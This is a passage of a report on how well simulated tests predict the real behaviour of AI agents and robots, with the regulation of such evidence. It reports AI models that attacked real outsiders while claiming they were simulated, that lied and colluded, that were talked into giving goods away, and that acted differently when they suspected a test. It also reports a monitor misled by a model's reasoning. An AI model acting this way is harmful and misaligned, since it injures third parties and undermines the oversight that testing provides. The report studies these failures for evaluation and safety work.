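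Some of that gap comes from the way they chose the tasks. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time will still fail five runs in a row about once in three attempts, so the agent's true success rate on the "0%" tasks was probably above zero. This can't easily explain the gap at the 60% level, where good and bad luck in the five runs should roughly balance. Zhou and colleagues calculated a similar error for their own simulated customers, which was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. Separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. By this measure, the best simulated customers were almost as close to people as groups of people were to each other, even though the simulated customers wrote very differently from people.

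The error was larger for some customers than for others:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It also grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people. The differences between countries could be due to chance, because each country had only about 40 participants. With samples that small,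 even a perfect simulation would show a calibration error of about 7 points.

A test with one standard simulated customer can't show any of this, because the customer always writes the same way. A shop could approve its agent on a 50% success rate and then serve one group of customers much worse than another.

### Why better instructions don't solve the problem

Seshadri and colleagues tried two ways of making the simulated customer behave more like a person, and both reduced the calibration error for some groups but increased it for others. When they told the customer to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the customer a name and a city from a particular country, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

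Zhou and colleagues used their own findings to write instructions telling the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the instructions made the customer less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did and showed less emotion than it had without them. Its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared 12 models with published experiments on people and found that newer and larger models didn't reliably match people's responses better. This matters for a refund agent, whose tests depend on how readily customers hand over personal details.

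Volunteers with a script may also differ from customers who want something for themselves. *When AI plays the customer*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, describes a study by Liang Chen of 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a matchmaking service in China. Simulated customers received the same conversation histories and wrote the next message. They imitated buyers fairly well but showed too much interest when they played people who hadn't bought. The real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for the simulated ones. When Chen told the simulated customers that they could walk away, they became more resistant in general, including when they played buyers. A sales agent tuned on simulated customers like these could learn to apply pressure that makes real customers leave.

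Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set with people to check whether the agents rank in the same order. Neither τ-bench study measured how often the order holds, because each gave its human participants only one agent. As with robots, a simulation that inflates every agent's score equally can still rank them. But if simulated customers inflate the score of the version that copes worst with vague requests, a team will choose the wrong one.

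### A simulated business and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, took an agent from simulation into a real business. In its benchmark Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. Some models build up substantial net worth, according to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026). Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026) calls the first results, from February 2025, encouraging.

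The real shop, Project Vend, opened that March in Anthropic's San Francisco office and consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it could also search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack.

Claudius lost money, and Anthropic reports that mischievous employees goaded it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Part of the problem was that it had no inventory system where it could look up what it had paid, as Vedomosti points out, and the rest was how it dealt with customers. A simulated customer that only decides whether to buy at the listed price can't expose that second weakness. It has to be able to ask for a discount, invent a reason for it and come back after a refusal.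 The tester also has to give it the goal of getting a better price, because it gains nothing when the agent gives in, whereas Anthropic's employees got cheap goods and some entertainment.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs introduced newer models, better tools, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and that weeks with negative margins largely disappeared. The manager deserves only some of the credit, because although it cut discounts by 80%, it also tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused, according to HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business*. Since the changes were made together, nobody can tell which of them made the shop profitable.

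A trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom in late 2025 showed how much the results depended on the customers. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד* gives the newspaper's account. While only a handful of employees could write to Claudius, the agent running the vending machine, it followed its rules strictly. Then almost 70 journalists joined the channel. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius, until it accepted that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 and announced free goods for everyone. Another cited an invented company rule. Within days, Claudius had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt or losses.

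This agent would have passed a short test with a few cooperative customers. To expose its weakness, a simulation would need long conversations, customers who lie about the rules, and many customers dealing with the same running copy of the agent, so that a concession to one affects the next. τ-bench lacks the last of these because each of its conversations is independent.

These shops are still weak evidence about how well Vending-Bench predicts real results. Nobody ran the same model with the same tools, stock and customers in both settings, and employees of an AI company and journalists looking for a story are harder on an agent than ordinary shoppers are. The simulated score also measures only money, so an owner who picks an agent by that score may get one that cheats. According to a TechCrunch report reposted by LampLighter (2026) in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending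 Machine*, Claude Opus 5 got the best result so far by lying and colluding.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, started with $100,000 and manages two human employees. The founders want to use its failures to improve their benchmarks. In September 2026, a visiting reporter found no customers and the business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One visit is weak evidence about a year's trade, but it suggests that an agent can fail to attract customers, which a test like τ-bench can't show because every simulated customer in it has already chosen to deal with the business.

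## What a test misses when the environment is incomplete

Every simulated environment leaves out some real situations. For example, τ-bench leaves out the people who never become customers. No number of simulated runs can show how often the system fails in the missing situations.

### The limit set by the uncovered share

The uncovered share, m, is the fraction of real situations that the simulated environment cannot represent. Let p_in be the system's failure rate in the situations the environment can represent, and p_out its failure rate in all the others. Then

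real failure rate = (1 − m) × p_in + m × p_out

Simulated runs only provide evidence about p_in. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator has no glass doors or mirrors, which can confuse a distance sensor, and 1% of real deliveries involve one. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the 3/n rule puts p_in below 0.003%. But p_out could be 100%, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.99 × 0.003% + 1%, or about 1.003%.

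| Clean simulated runs | Worst case if m is 1% | Worst case if m is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.99% | 1.10% |
| 3,000 | 1.10% | 0.20% |
| 100,000 | 1.003% | 0.103% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0003% | 0.1003% |

Going from 100,000 runs to a million lowers the limit by less than 0.003 percentage points, while adding nine tenths of the missing situations to the simulator lowers it by 0.9 points. Even these limits assume that the simulator gives the right failure rate for the situations it does cover.

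Assuming a 100% failure rate in uncovered situations is pessimistic, but the rate there can be far higher than in covered ones. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on laboratory and household tasks that pair a harmless-sounding instruction with a hazard in the scene. In one task, someone asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. The study posed each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose or carried out the hazardous action in 2% of the chat runs and 80% of the runs with the arm. A team that could test only in chat would have measured the 2%. The three models with private weights showed no measurable increase, so testers cannot apply a standard correction to the chat result.

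A few real tests in the uncovered situations can lower the limit more than any number of simulated ones. If the robot passes 50 real tests with glass doors and mirrors, p_out is below about 6%, and the limit on the overall rate falls from 1.003% to about 0.06%. (Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so the combination has at least 90%.) This works only if the 50 tests are a random sample of the uncovered situations, and the team can't sample situations it hasn't thought of. The team could also keep the robot away from glass doors, but that too works only for situations it knows about.

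### Estimating the uncovered share from field logs

Good–Turing estimation uses a log of real episodes to estimate the chance that the next episode will be of a type not yet in the log. The tester sorts the episodes into situation types, counts the types that occur exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of episodes. If 12 types occur exactly once in a log of 4,000 deliveries, the estimate is 12/4,000, or 0.3%.

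To see why, take one delivery out of the log and check whether the other 3,999 include its type. They lack it only if that delivery was the sole example, which is true of 12 deliveries in 4,000. In symbols, if type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in N episodes is

Σ N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Dividing by N gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the chance that an episode belongs to a type that did not appear in the previous N − 1 episodes. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 types, and the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

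This is the share of situations missing from the log, whereas m is the share missing from the simulator. To estimate m, the tester also has to check which of the logged types the simulator can produce. If it can't produce the types behind 28 of the 4,000 deliveries, that adds 0.7%, so m is about 1%. The true value may be somewhat lower, because the simulator could cover some situations that aren't in the log. Building the 28 known cases into the simulator would reduce m to about 0.3%.

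The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides situations into types. If "person in corridor" is a single type, few types will occur only once and the log will look complete. If every combination of lighting, clothing and walking speed is its own type, nearly every delivery will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. A sensible division separates situations whose differences could plausibly change what the robot does, and the tester should choose it before counting.

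The calculation assumes that future episodes come from the same distribution as the logged ones. If the warehouse opens a loading bay with forklifts, the old log can't show how many deliveries will now encounter a forklift. The assumption also fails if an attacker looks for gaps in the test environment.

When an agent modifies itself, an estimate of how often it will meet new types of situation can become wrong even if the world hasn't changed. Suppose the refund agent builds a tool for contacting couriers and starts using it in a fifth of its cases. The log from before the change still gives an estimate of 0.3%, but 20% of the agent's work is now of a kind not in the log. The tester therefore has to start the estimate again whenever a change alters which situations the agent gets into. The tester can also check the estimate against later deliveries. At 0.3%, about three of the next 1,000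 should be of new types, so if 15 are, the tester should stop relying on the estimate.

Trials in a contained but otherwise real setting can reveal types of failure that nobody would have put in a simulator. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to edit their own operating instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. In one of the eleven cases the team describes, an agent trying to protect confidential information had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the information was gone. A mock email service with a working delete button would not have produced this failure. Like any search for failures, the trial can't measure how often agents fail.

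### When the model notices the test

If a language model notices flaws in an environment, it may also behave differently, which can bias the measured failure rate in either direction. With evaluation awareness, the model recognises that it is being tested. A refund agent might then refuse a fraudulent claim that it would have paid in real use, making the measured rate too low. With simulation awareness, the model believes that the people, services or tool results are simulated. The same agent might then pay the claim because it treats the money as imaginary, making the measured rate too high. Both effects can occur in the same set of tests and may partly cancel out.

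Small errors can reveal to an AI system that it is being tested. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes an experiment in which six assistants spent up to 12 simulated weeks trying to recover a fare after the deadline for claims. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, recognised that it was being tested after an error in a web form. Each assistant had only one run, so nobody can tell how much this changed Gemini's behaviour.

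In SayDo, Alt used a language model to search the tested models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected they were being tested. The models took the hazardous action in 29% of the runs with such signs (115 of 397) and in 38% of the runs without them (900 of 2,365). Alt warns that if this pattern holds more widely, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in real use.

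Part of the difference has another explanation. The models suspected a test most often in the settings closest to ordinary chat, where they also acted more safely in general. The published counts for each setting show how large a gap this would produce by itself, if suspicion made no difference within any setting:

| Model | Unsafe, test suspected | Unsafe, no sign of suspicion | Gap | Gap expected from the settings alone |
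|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.3% | 39.3% | 14.9 points | 9.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | 24.7% | 37.9% | 13.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.1% | 62.6% | 5.4 points | 7.2 points |

The mix of settings accounts for all of the gap for Qwen and over 60% of it for DeepSeek and Kimi. The mix of tasks could explain some of the 5 or so points that remain for those two. SayDo is therefore weak evidence that suspicion made these models safer.

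A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act more cautiously. In one run, DeepSeek noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse. It then guessed that following the instruction was the expected response, and poured bleach into hydrochloric acid.

### The Mythos 5 investigation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise. The model tried to attack real people outside the exercise and called them simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the Institute's attempt to find out why.

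Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it acted against a software maintainer, using simulated tool responses so that it could do no harm. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four of these, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task without being asked, it went on with the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 pieces. Asking a model about an action is evidently a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Adding a section that told the model not to attack reduced the number of attacks to 3 in 25 runs.

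Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave about whether the maintainer was real. One was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. All the invalid arguments they found supported the mistaken conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

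To test whether the behaviour was a one-off, they ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and a tempting route through an outsider. Mythos 5 attempted the final unsanctioned step in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%.

Astra's 32% figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Among the other models, only GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements in more than 10% of runs (24%). Astra might hold back if it thought the systems were real, in which case 32% is too high an estimate of how often it would attack them. But the attacks broke its instructions whether or not anyone could get hurt.

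Anthropic's newer models attempted the final step much less often than Mythos 5. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Better alignment could explain the lower rates, but so could a greater ability to recognise an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. The Institute therefore could not attribute the lower rates to better alignment.

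Excluding the runs in which a model voiced suspicion wouldn't be enough to make the comparison fair, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time. A fair comparison would need scenarios that the old and new models believe are real equally often.

GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step, but when it gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm or the rules. It might have gone further in an environment with fewer obstacles, so even a rate of zero can be misleading.

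Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing a model's bad behaviour on the grounds that it called its surroundings simulated, because models also say this when it is false. They cite an OpenAI figure that simulation awareness appeared in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic from real use, and GPT-5.2 occasionally wrote in real conversations that someone was testing its alignment.

### Tests that reached real systems by mistake

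Like the Institute's exercise, some of Anthropic's reached outsiders. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercises had noticed the error.

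The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company with the same name as the fictional target and carried on, reaching a database of several hundred customer or business records. Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, after persuading itself that the internet it was using was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. At the time, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

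Anthropic later revised its view, acknowledging in a September assessment that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most replays.

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on what it was permitted to do. In the replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a business several years old left the rate at about 67%, but a notice forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and a firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. This suggests the simple precaution of stating in the instructions exactly which systems the agent may touch. The original instructions set no limits on where it could look.

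Anthropic also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the task. It tried to abort, but the command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts it broke into outsiders' systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious. The ability to abort a task is part of an agent's environment, and a test where it doesn't work can produce failures that have little to do with ordinary use.

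Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests had indicated behaviour this severe. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution. This was a situation the tests did not cover, in the sense of m, and repeating them would not have exposed it.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model had written that the setting was at least partly fake, which was correct this time. The new test covers the situation but doesn't remove the bias that arises when a model recognizes it is in a simulation.

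The incidents also exposed a weakness in automated graders. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Can behavioural tests verify safety?

If a model can behave well whenever it recognises a test, testing may be unable to verify some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this about claims that a model lacks some property, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to deceive. A model that hides such a property during every test produces the same results as a model that never had it.

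Suppose a tester thinks that a model has a 90% chance of being sound, a 9% chance of having a fault that tests would expose, and a 1% chance of having a fault that it hides in every test. After a very long clean record, the tester can rule out the second possibility. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hidden fault is then 1/91, or about 1.1%, slightly higher than before testing. The chance that the model is sound has risen from 90% to 98.9%, but more clean runs will not reduce the remaining 1.1%.

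Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model. They propose using probes that look for a pattern in the model's internal activations, experiments that alter internal components to see whether behaviour changes, and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They accept that these methods are immature. A probe can give repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing, and developers could train a model to satisfy it. For the largest models, parts of the proposal aren't yet practical in the secure setting outside auditors would need. The Mythos 5 case supports their caution, because even with full access to the model, Anthropic found only weak evidence in its internal analyses that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

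One objection is that aviation and medicine also rely on tests to support claims about rare disasters. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields understand fairly well how things fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions. Nobody can yet define such limits for a frontier language model.

The argument holds for a model that always correctly identifies whether it is being tested, but that is a demanding condition. Suppose a model with a hidden fault misclassifies 1% of tests as real use and misbehaves in a tenth of those. It then fails one test in 1,000, and its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure is only about 5%. A clean record is therefore good evidence against a fault that is imperfectly hidden. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the model misclassifies tests, so making tests more realistic can strengthen it more than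 adding tests. Newer models tend to be better at recognising tests, which weakens the evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu would keep behavioural tests, which they consider sufficient to show that a model has a particular capability or to measure bias and robustness within stated conditions. Tests can also expose failures, since a model that attacks an outsider in a simulation has shown that it can choose to do so.

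Rankings of risk seem to survive changes of environment better than absolute rates do. The Institute and Anthropic both tested these four models in simulated cybersecurity exercises:

| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: attempted the final step | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

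The rates differ widely, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and its automated tester tried to provoke them. But Mythos 5 has the highest rate and Opus 4.8 the second highest in both columns. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were unrelated, because both teams used versions of the auditing tool Petri, and the newer models' awareness of being tested may have lowered their rates in both columns. A team deciding which of the four models most needs restrictions would still choose Mythos 5 from either column, but neither column gives the rate to expect in real use.

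## What regulators require before they accept simulated evidence

Regulators who accept simulated evidence also ask for evidence about the simulator, because a simulated failure rate can be badly wrong. The most detailed of these rules are for driverless vehicles. Medical-device law and the EU's AI Act deal with what happens to an approval when the product keeps changing.

### Credibility assessment in the EU

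A manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle model in the EU. Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, sets the conditions for vehicles that drive themselves. It allows simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road, but simulation can't replace the required physical tests. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of real tests, such as other vehicles cutting in. It chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature, which makes it harder to tune a car to the tests. The authority must also check how the vehicle reacts to an injected fault in any individual unit.

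A credibility assessment decides what a simulator is good enough to be used for. The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook" that covers:

| Subject | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the tests are for, the simulator's assumptions and limits, and why the permitted difference from reality is acceptable |
| Data | The data behind the simulator, their quality, and how they set its parameters |
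| Software | Checks for coding errors, numerical errors and inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour |
| Sensitivity | Which parameters affect the results most |
| Validation | How closely simulated results match real ones |
| Uncertainty | How errors in the inputs, parameters and structure affect the results |
| People | Why the teams that validate and use the simulator are competent |
| Versions | What changed in each release, and which release produced each result |

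To validate a simulator, the manufacturer chooses measures such as the car's position over time or the moment it starts braking, sets a threshold for agreement, and shows that the simulator meets it. If the results remain uncertain, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin. A simulator with random elements must also be able to repeat a run exactly. The old version of CARLA that Osikowicz and colleagues tested would have had difficulty meeting this requirement.

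The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement. This is reasonable, because tests of lane keeping and pedestrian detection need different kinds of accuracy, but it leaves a lot to the authority's judgement. The regulation also doesn't explicitly require the manufacturer to tune the simulator on one set of data and validate it on another. Without that separation, a simulator can look more accurate than it is, as in the Habitat study. The authority may run its own physical tests to check the simulator, but doesn't have to.

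The rules on repeating the work after a change are even looser. Each release of the simulator needs its own documentation, including a record of the internal review that accepted it. But the regulation doesn't list the changes that require new physical comparisons, and it lets the manufacturer carry over earlier results. An authority should therefore ask which old results still apply. For example, if the manufacturer has replaced the tyre model, a braking comparison made with the old model is no longer evidence about the current simulator.

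Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical occurrences, such as collisions that injure someone, without delay. It must also show every year that the vehicles' performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. This helps check the simulator, because real traffic includes situations that nobody thought to simulate.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March. It added requirements for automated valet parking and began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, but it did not change the credibility assessment.

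### Are the UN rules in force?

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted worldwide rules on automated driving. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries approved identical rules in two votes, one for each of two international agreements. The rules have a different legal status under each.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the responsible committee established the rules in June as a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. This doesn't make the rules binding on manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start a process for bringing some or all of the text into its own law, but can decline if it gives its reasons.

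Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The rules here are UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' (2026) formal notice of 30 July gives members six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It will not take effect if more than a fifth of members object.

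The UN rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the standard in the January draft as driving at least as well as a competent and careful human. Manufacturers must show that their track and road tests are credible, as well as their simulations. Authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if the case is weak, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

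Regulators have not yet settled how much evidence will be enough. A guidance document on interpreting the rules is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). UN experts are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations, but GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

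UN Regulation No. 171 (also on EUR-Lex), which is already in force, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It includes an annex on assessing the credibility of virtual tests.

### Medical devices: approving the changes in advance

The driving rules mainly concern whether a test result can be trusted. When a system changes every month, regulators also have to decide whether last month's approval still applies. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the maker to submit a **predetermined change control plan** with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it don't need a new submission.

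The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

1. **A description of the modifications.** This lists the specific changes, and says whether they will be automatic and whether every device will get the same ones.
2. **A modification protocol.** For each change, this sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results needed to pass, and how the maker will install and monitor the update.
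3. **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a hospital monitor warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating. The maker's plan might allow retraining on new patients to reduce false alarms, provided that the monitor still detects at least 95% of real emergencies. If a retrained version detects only 93%, the maker can't install it under the plan. If retraining produces a version that predicts emergencies an hour ahead, the maker can't sell it for that purpose without a new submission, because the plan covered only reducing false alarms.

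In effect, the FDA approves an update gate along with the device. The statute also protects against one form of the gradual decline described earlier as "bio-creep". The FDA often clears a new device by comparing it with an older one, and the comparison must use the older device as it was before any changes under its plan. Small performance losses from planned updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next product.

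Unlike the statute, the guidance is not legally binding. A plan also works only if the maker can describe the changes specifically enough to test them, so it can't permit software to improve itself in whatever way it finds. The FDA's separate 2023 guidance on the credibility of simulations covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms, so it wouldn't apply to a learned video world model.

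### The AI Act and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider must also document how the system will stay compliant, but the Act doesn't set out a test protocol in as much detail as the FDA's guidance does.

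Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. For example, a recruitment system that rejects everyone from one college never gets data on how well those applicants would have done, and continued learning may strengthen the bias. Testers could look for this in simulation by letting the system learn from its own decisions over many rounds and including some applicants whose true ability they know.

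Providers don't have to meet these high-risk duties yet. The main ones were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

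### Aviation: learn on the ground, then freeze

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is stricter. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), a concept paper without legal force, covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in use. An aircraft could still record data for a later version, but the developer would have to retrain the model on the ground and show that the new version was safe.

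This keeps the approval from describing a system that no longer exists. It also gives up the benefit NASA sought in its F-15 trials, although the side effect those trials revealed is a good argument for caution.

### An evidence file for a robot that updates monthly

A company could combine the driving rules' simulation handbook with the FDA's change plan. Suppose it has several warehouses with a total of 100 delivery robots that each make 40 deliveries a day, and it retrains their braking policy every month. The requirement is that a robot comes within half a metre of a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries. The plan allows new weights for the braking policy, but a new sensor, a higher top speed or outdoor deliveries would need separate approval.

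With invented numbers, this month's file might contain:

| Stage | Result | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Paired real trials | In all 60 pairs, the real robot came at most 10 cm closer than the simulated one | No larger error |
| Simulated runs | 11 breaches in 20,000, with a 10 cm margin | 95% upper limit below 0.1% |
| Attended release: 2 robots for 3 days | No breaches in 240 deliveries | No breaches |
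| Limited release: 20 robots for 15 days | 4 breaches in 12,000 deliveries | At most 6 breaches and no contact with a person |

The paired trials, which use a dummy in place of a person, determine the margin for the simulated runs. The real robot may come 10 cm closer than the simulated one, so the company counts any simulated distance below 0.6 metres as a breach. The 11 breaches give a rate of 0.055%, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.09%, so the candidate passes.

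Sixty good pairs aren't enough to release the candidate to every robot. They show only that the error exceeds 10 cm in fewer than about 5% of scenarios, and 5% is 50 times the permitted breach rate. The company therefore needs real deliveries, starting with two robots that each have an attendant with a stop button. Even 240 deliveries without a breach would show only that the breach rate is below about 1.2%, but this trial should reveal any gross error before the candidate reaches more people.

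The limited release has a stricter test, which a candidate passes if it has six or fewer breaches in 12,000 deliveries. If the true breach rate were exactly 0.1%, the company would expect 12 breaches, and the chance of six or fewer would be just under 5%. A candidate with a true rate of 0.04% would pass about 79% of the time. Requiring zero breaches would be a mistake, because that candidate would then fail more than 99% of the time. These calculations assume that deliveries are independent, so the company should spread the 20 robots over different warehouses.

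Ceiling cameras should record the distances, because a robot with a faulty sensor may not register its own breach. The other 80 robots stay on the old version and act as a control. If breaches rise in both groups, the warehouses have probably changed, and going back to the old version won't solve the problem.

The company has to put the rollback condition in the file before the release starts. During the limited release, the 20 robots return to the old version after a seventh breach or any contact with a person. After the full release, the fleet makes 28,000 deliveries a week. A candidate with a true rate of 0.04% would average about 11 breaches a week, and one at the limit would average 28, so the company could roll back after more than 20 in a week. The rollback must restore everything the update changed, including maps and settings, and the company should rehearse it first.

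The two releases take 18 days, which leaves less than two weeks before the next update is due. Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. If twelve candidates in a year all had a true rate of exactly 0.1%, the chance that at least one got through the limited release would be about 43%. The company can reduce that chance by sharing one error budget across the year, but each test would then need more deliveries. Updating every three months might be more practical.

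### Self-modifying language-model agents

None of these rules gives a comparable procedure for a language-model agent that rewrites its own memory, prompts or code. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, but that duty covers the model, not the notes an agent later writes for itself. The provisions on continued learning would cover an agent in a high-risk use such as recruitment, but the Act doesn't specify whether an agent "continues to learn" if it saves notes while its weights stay fixed. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would not normally be high-risk.

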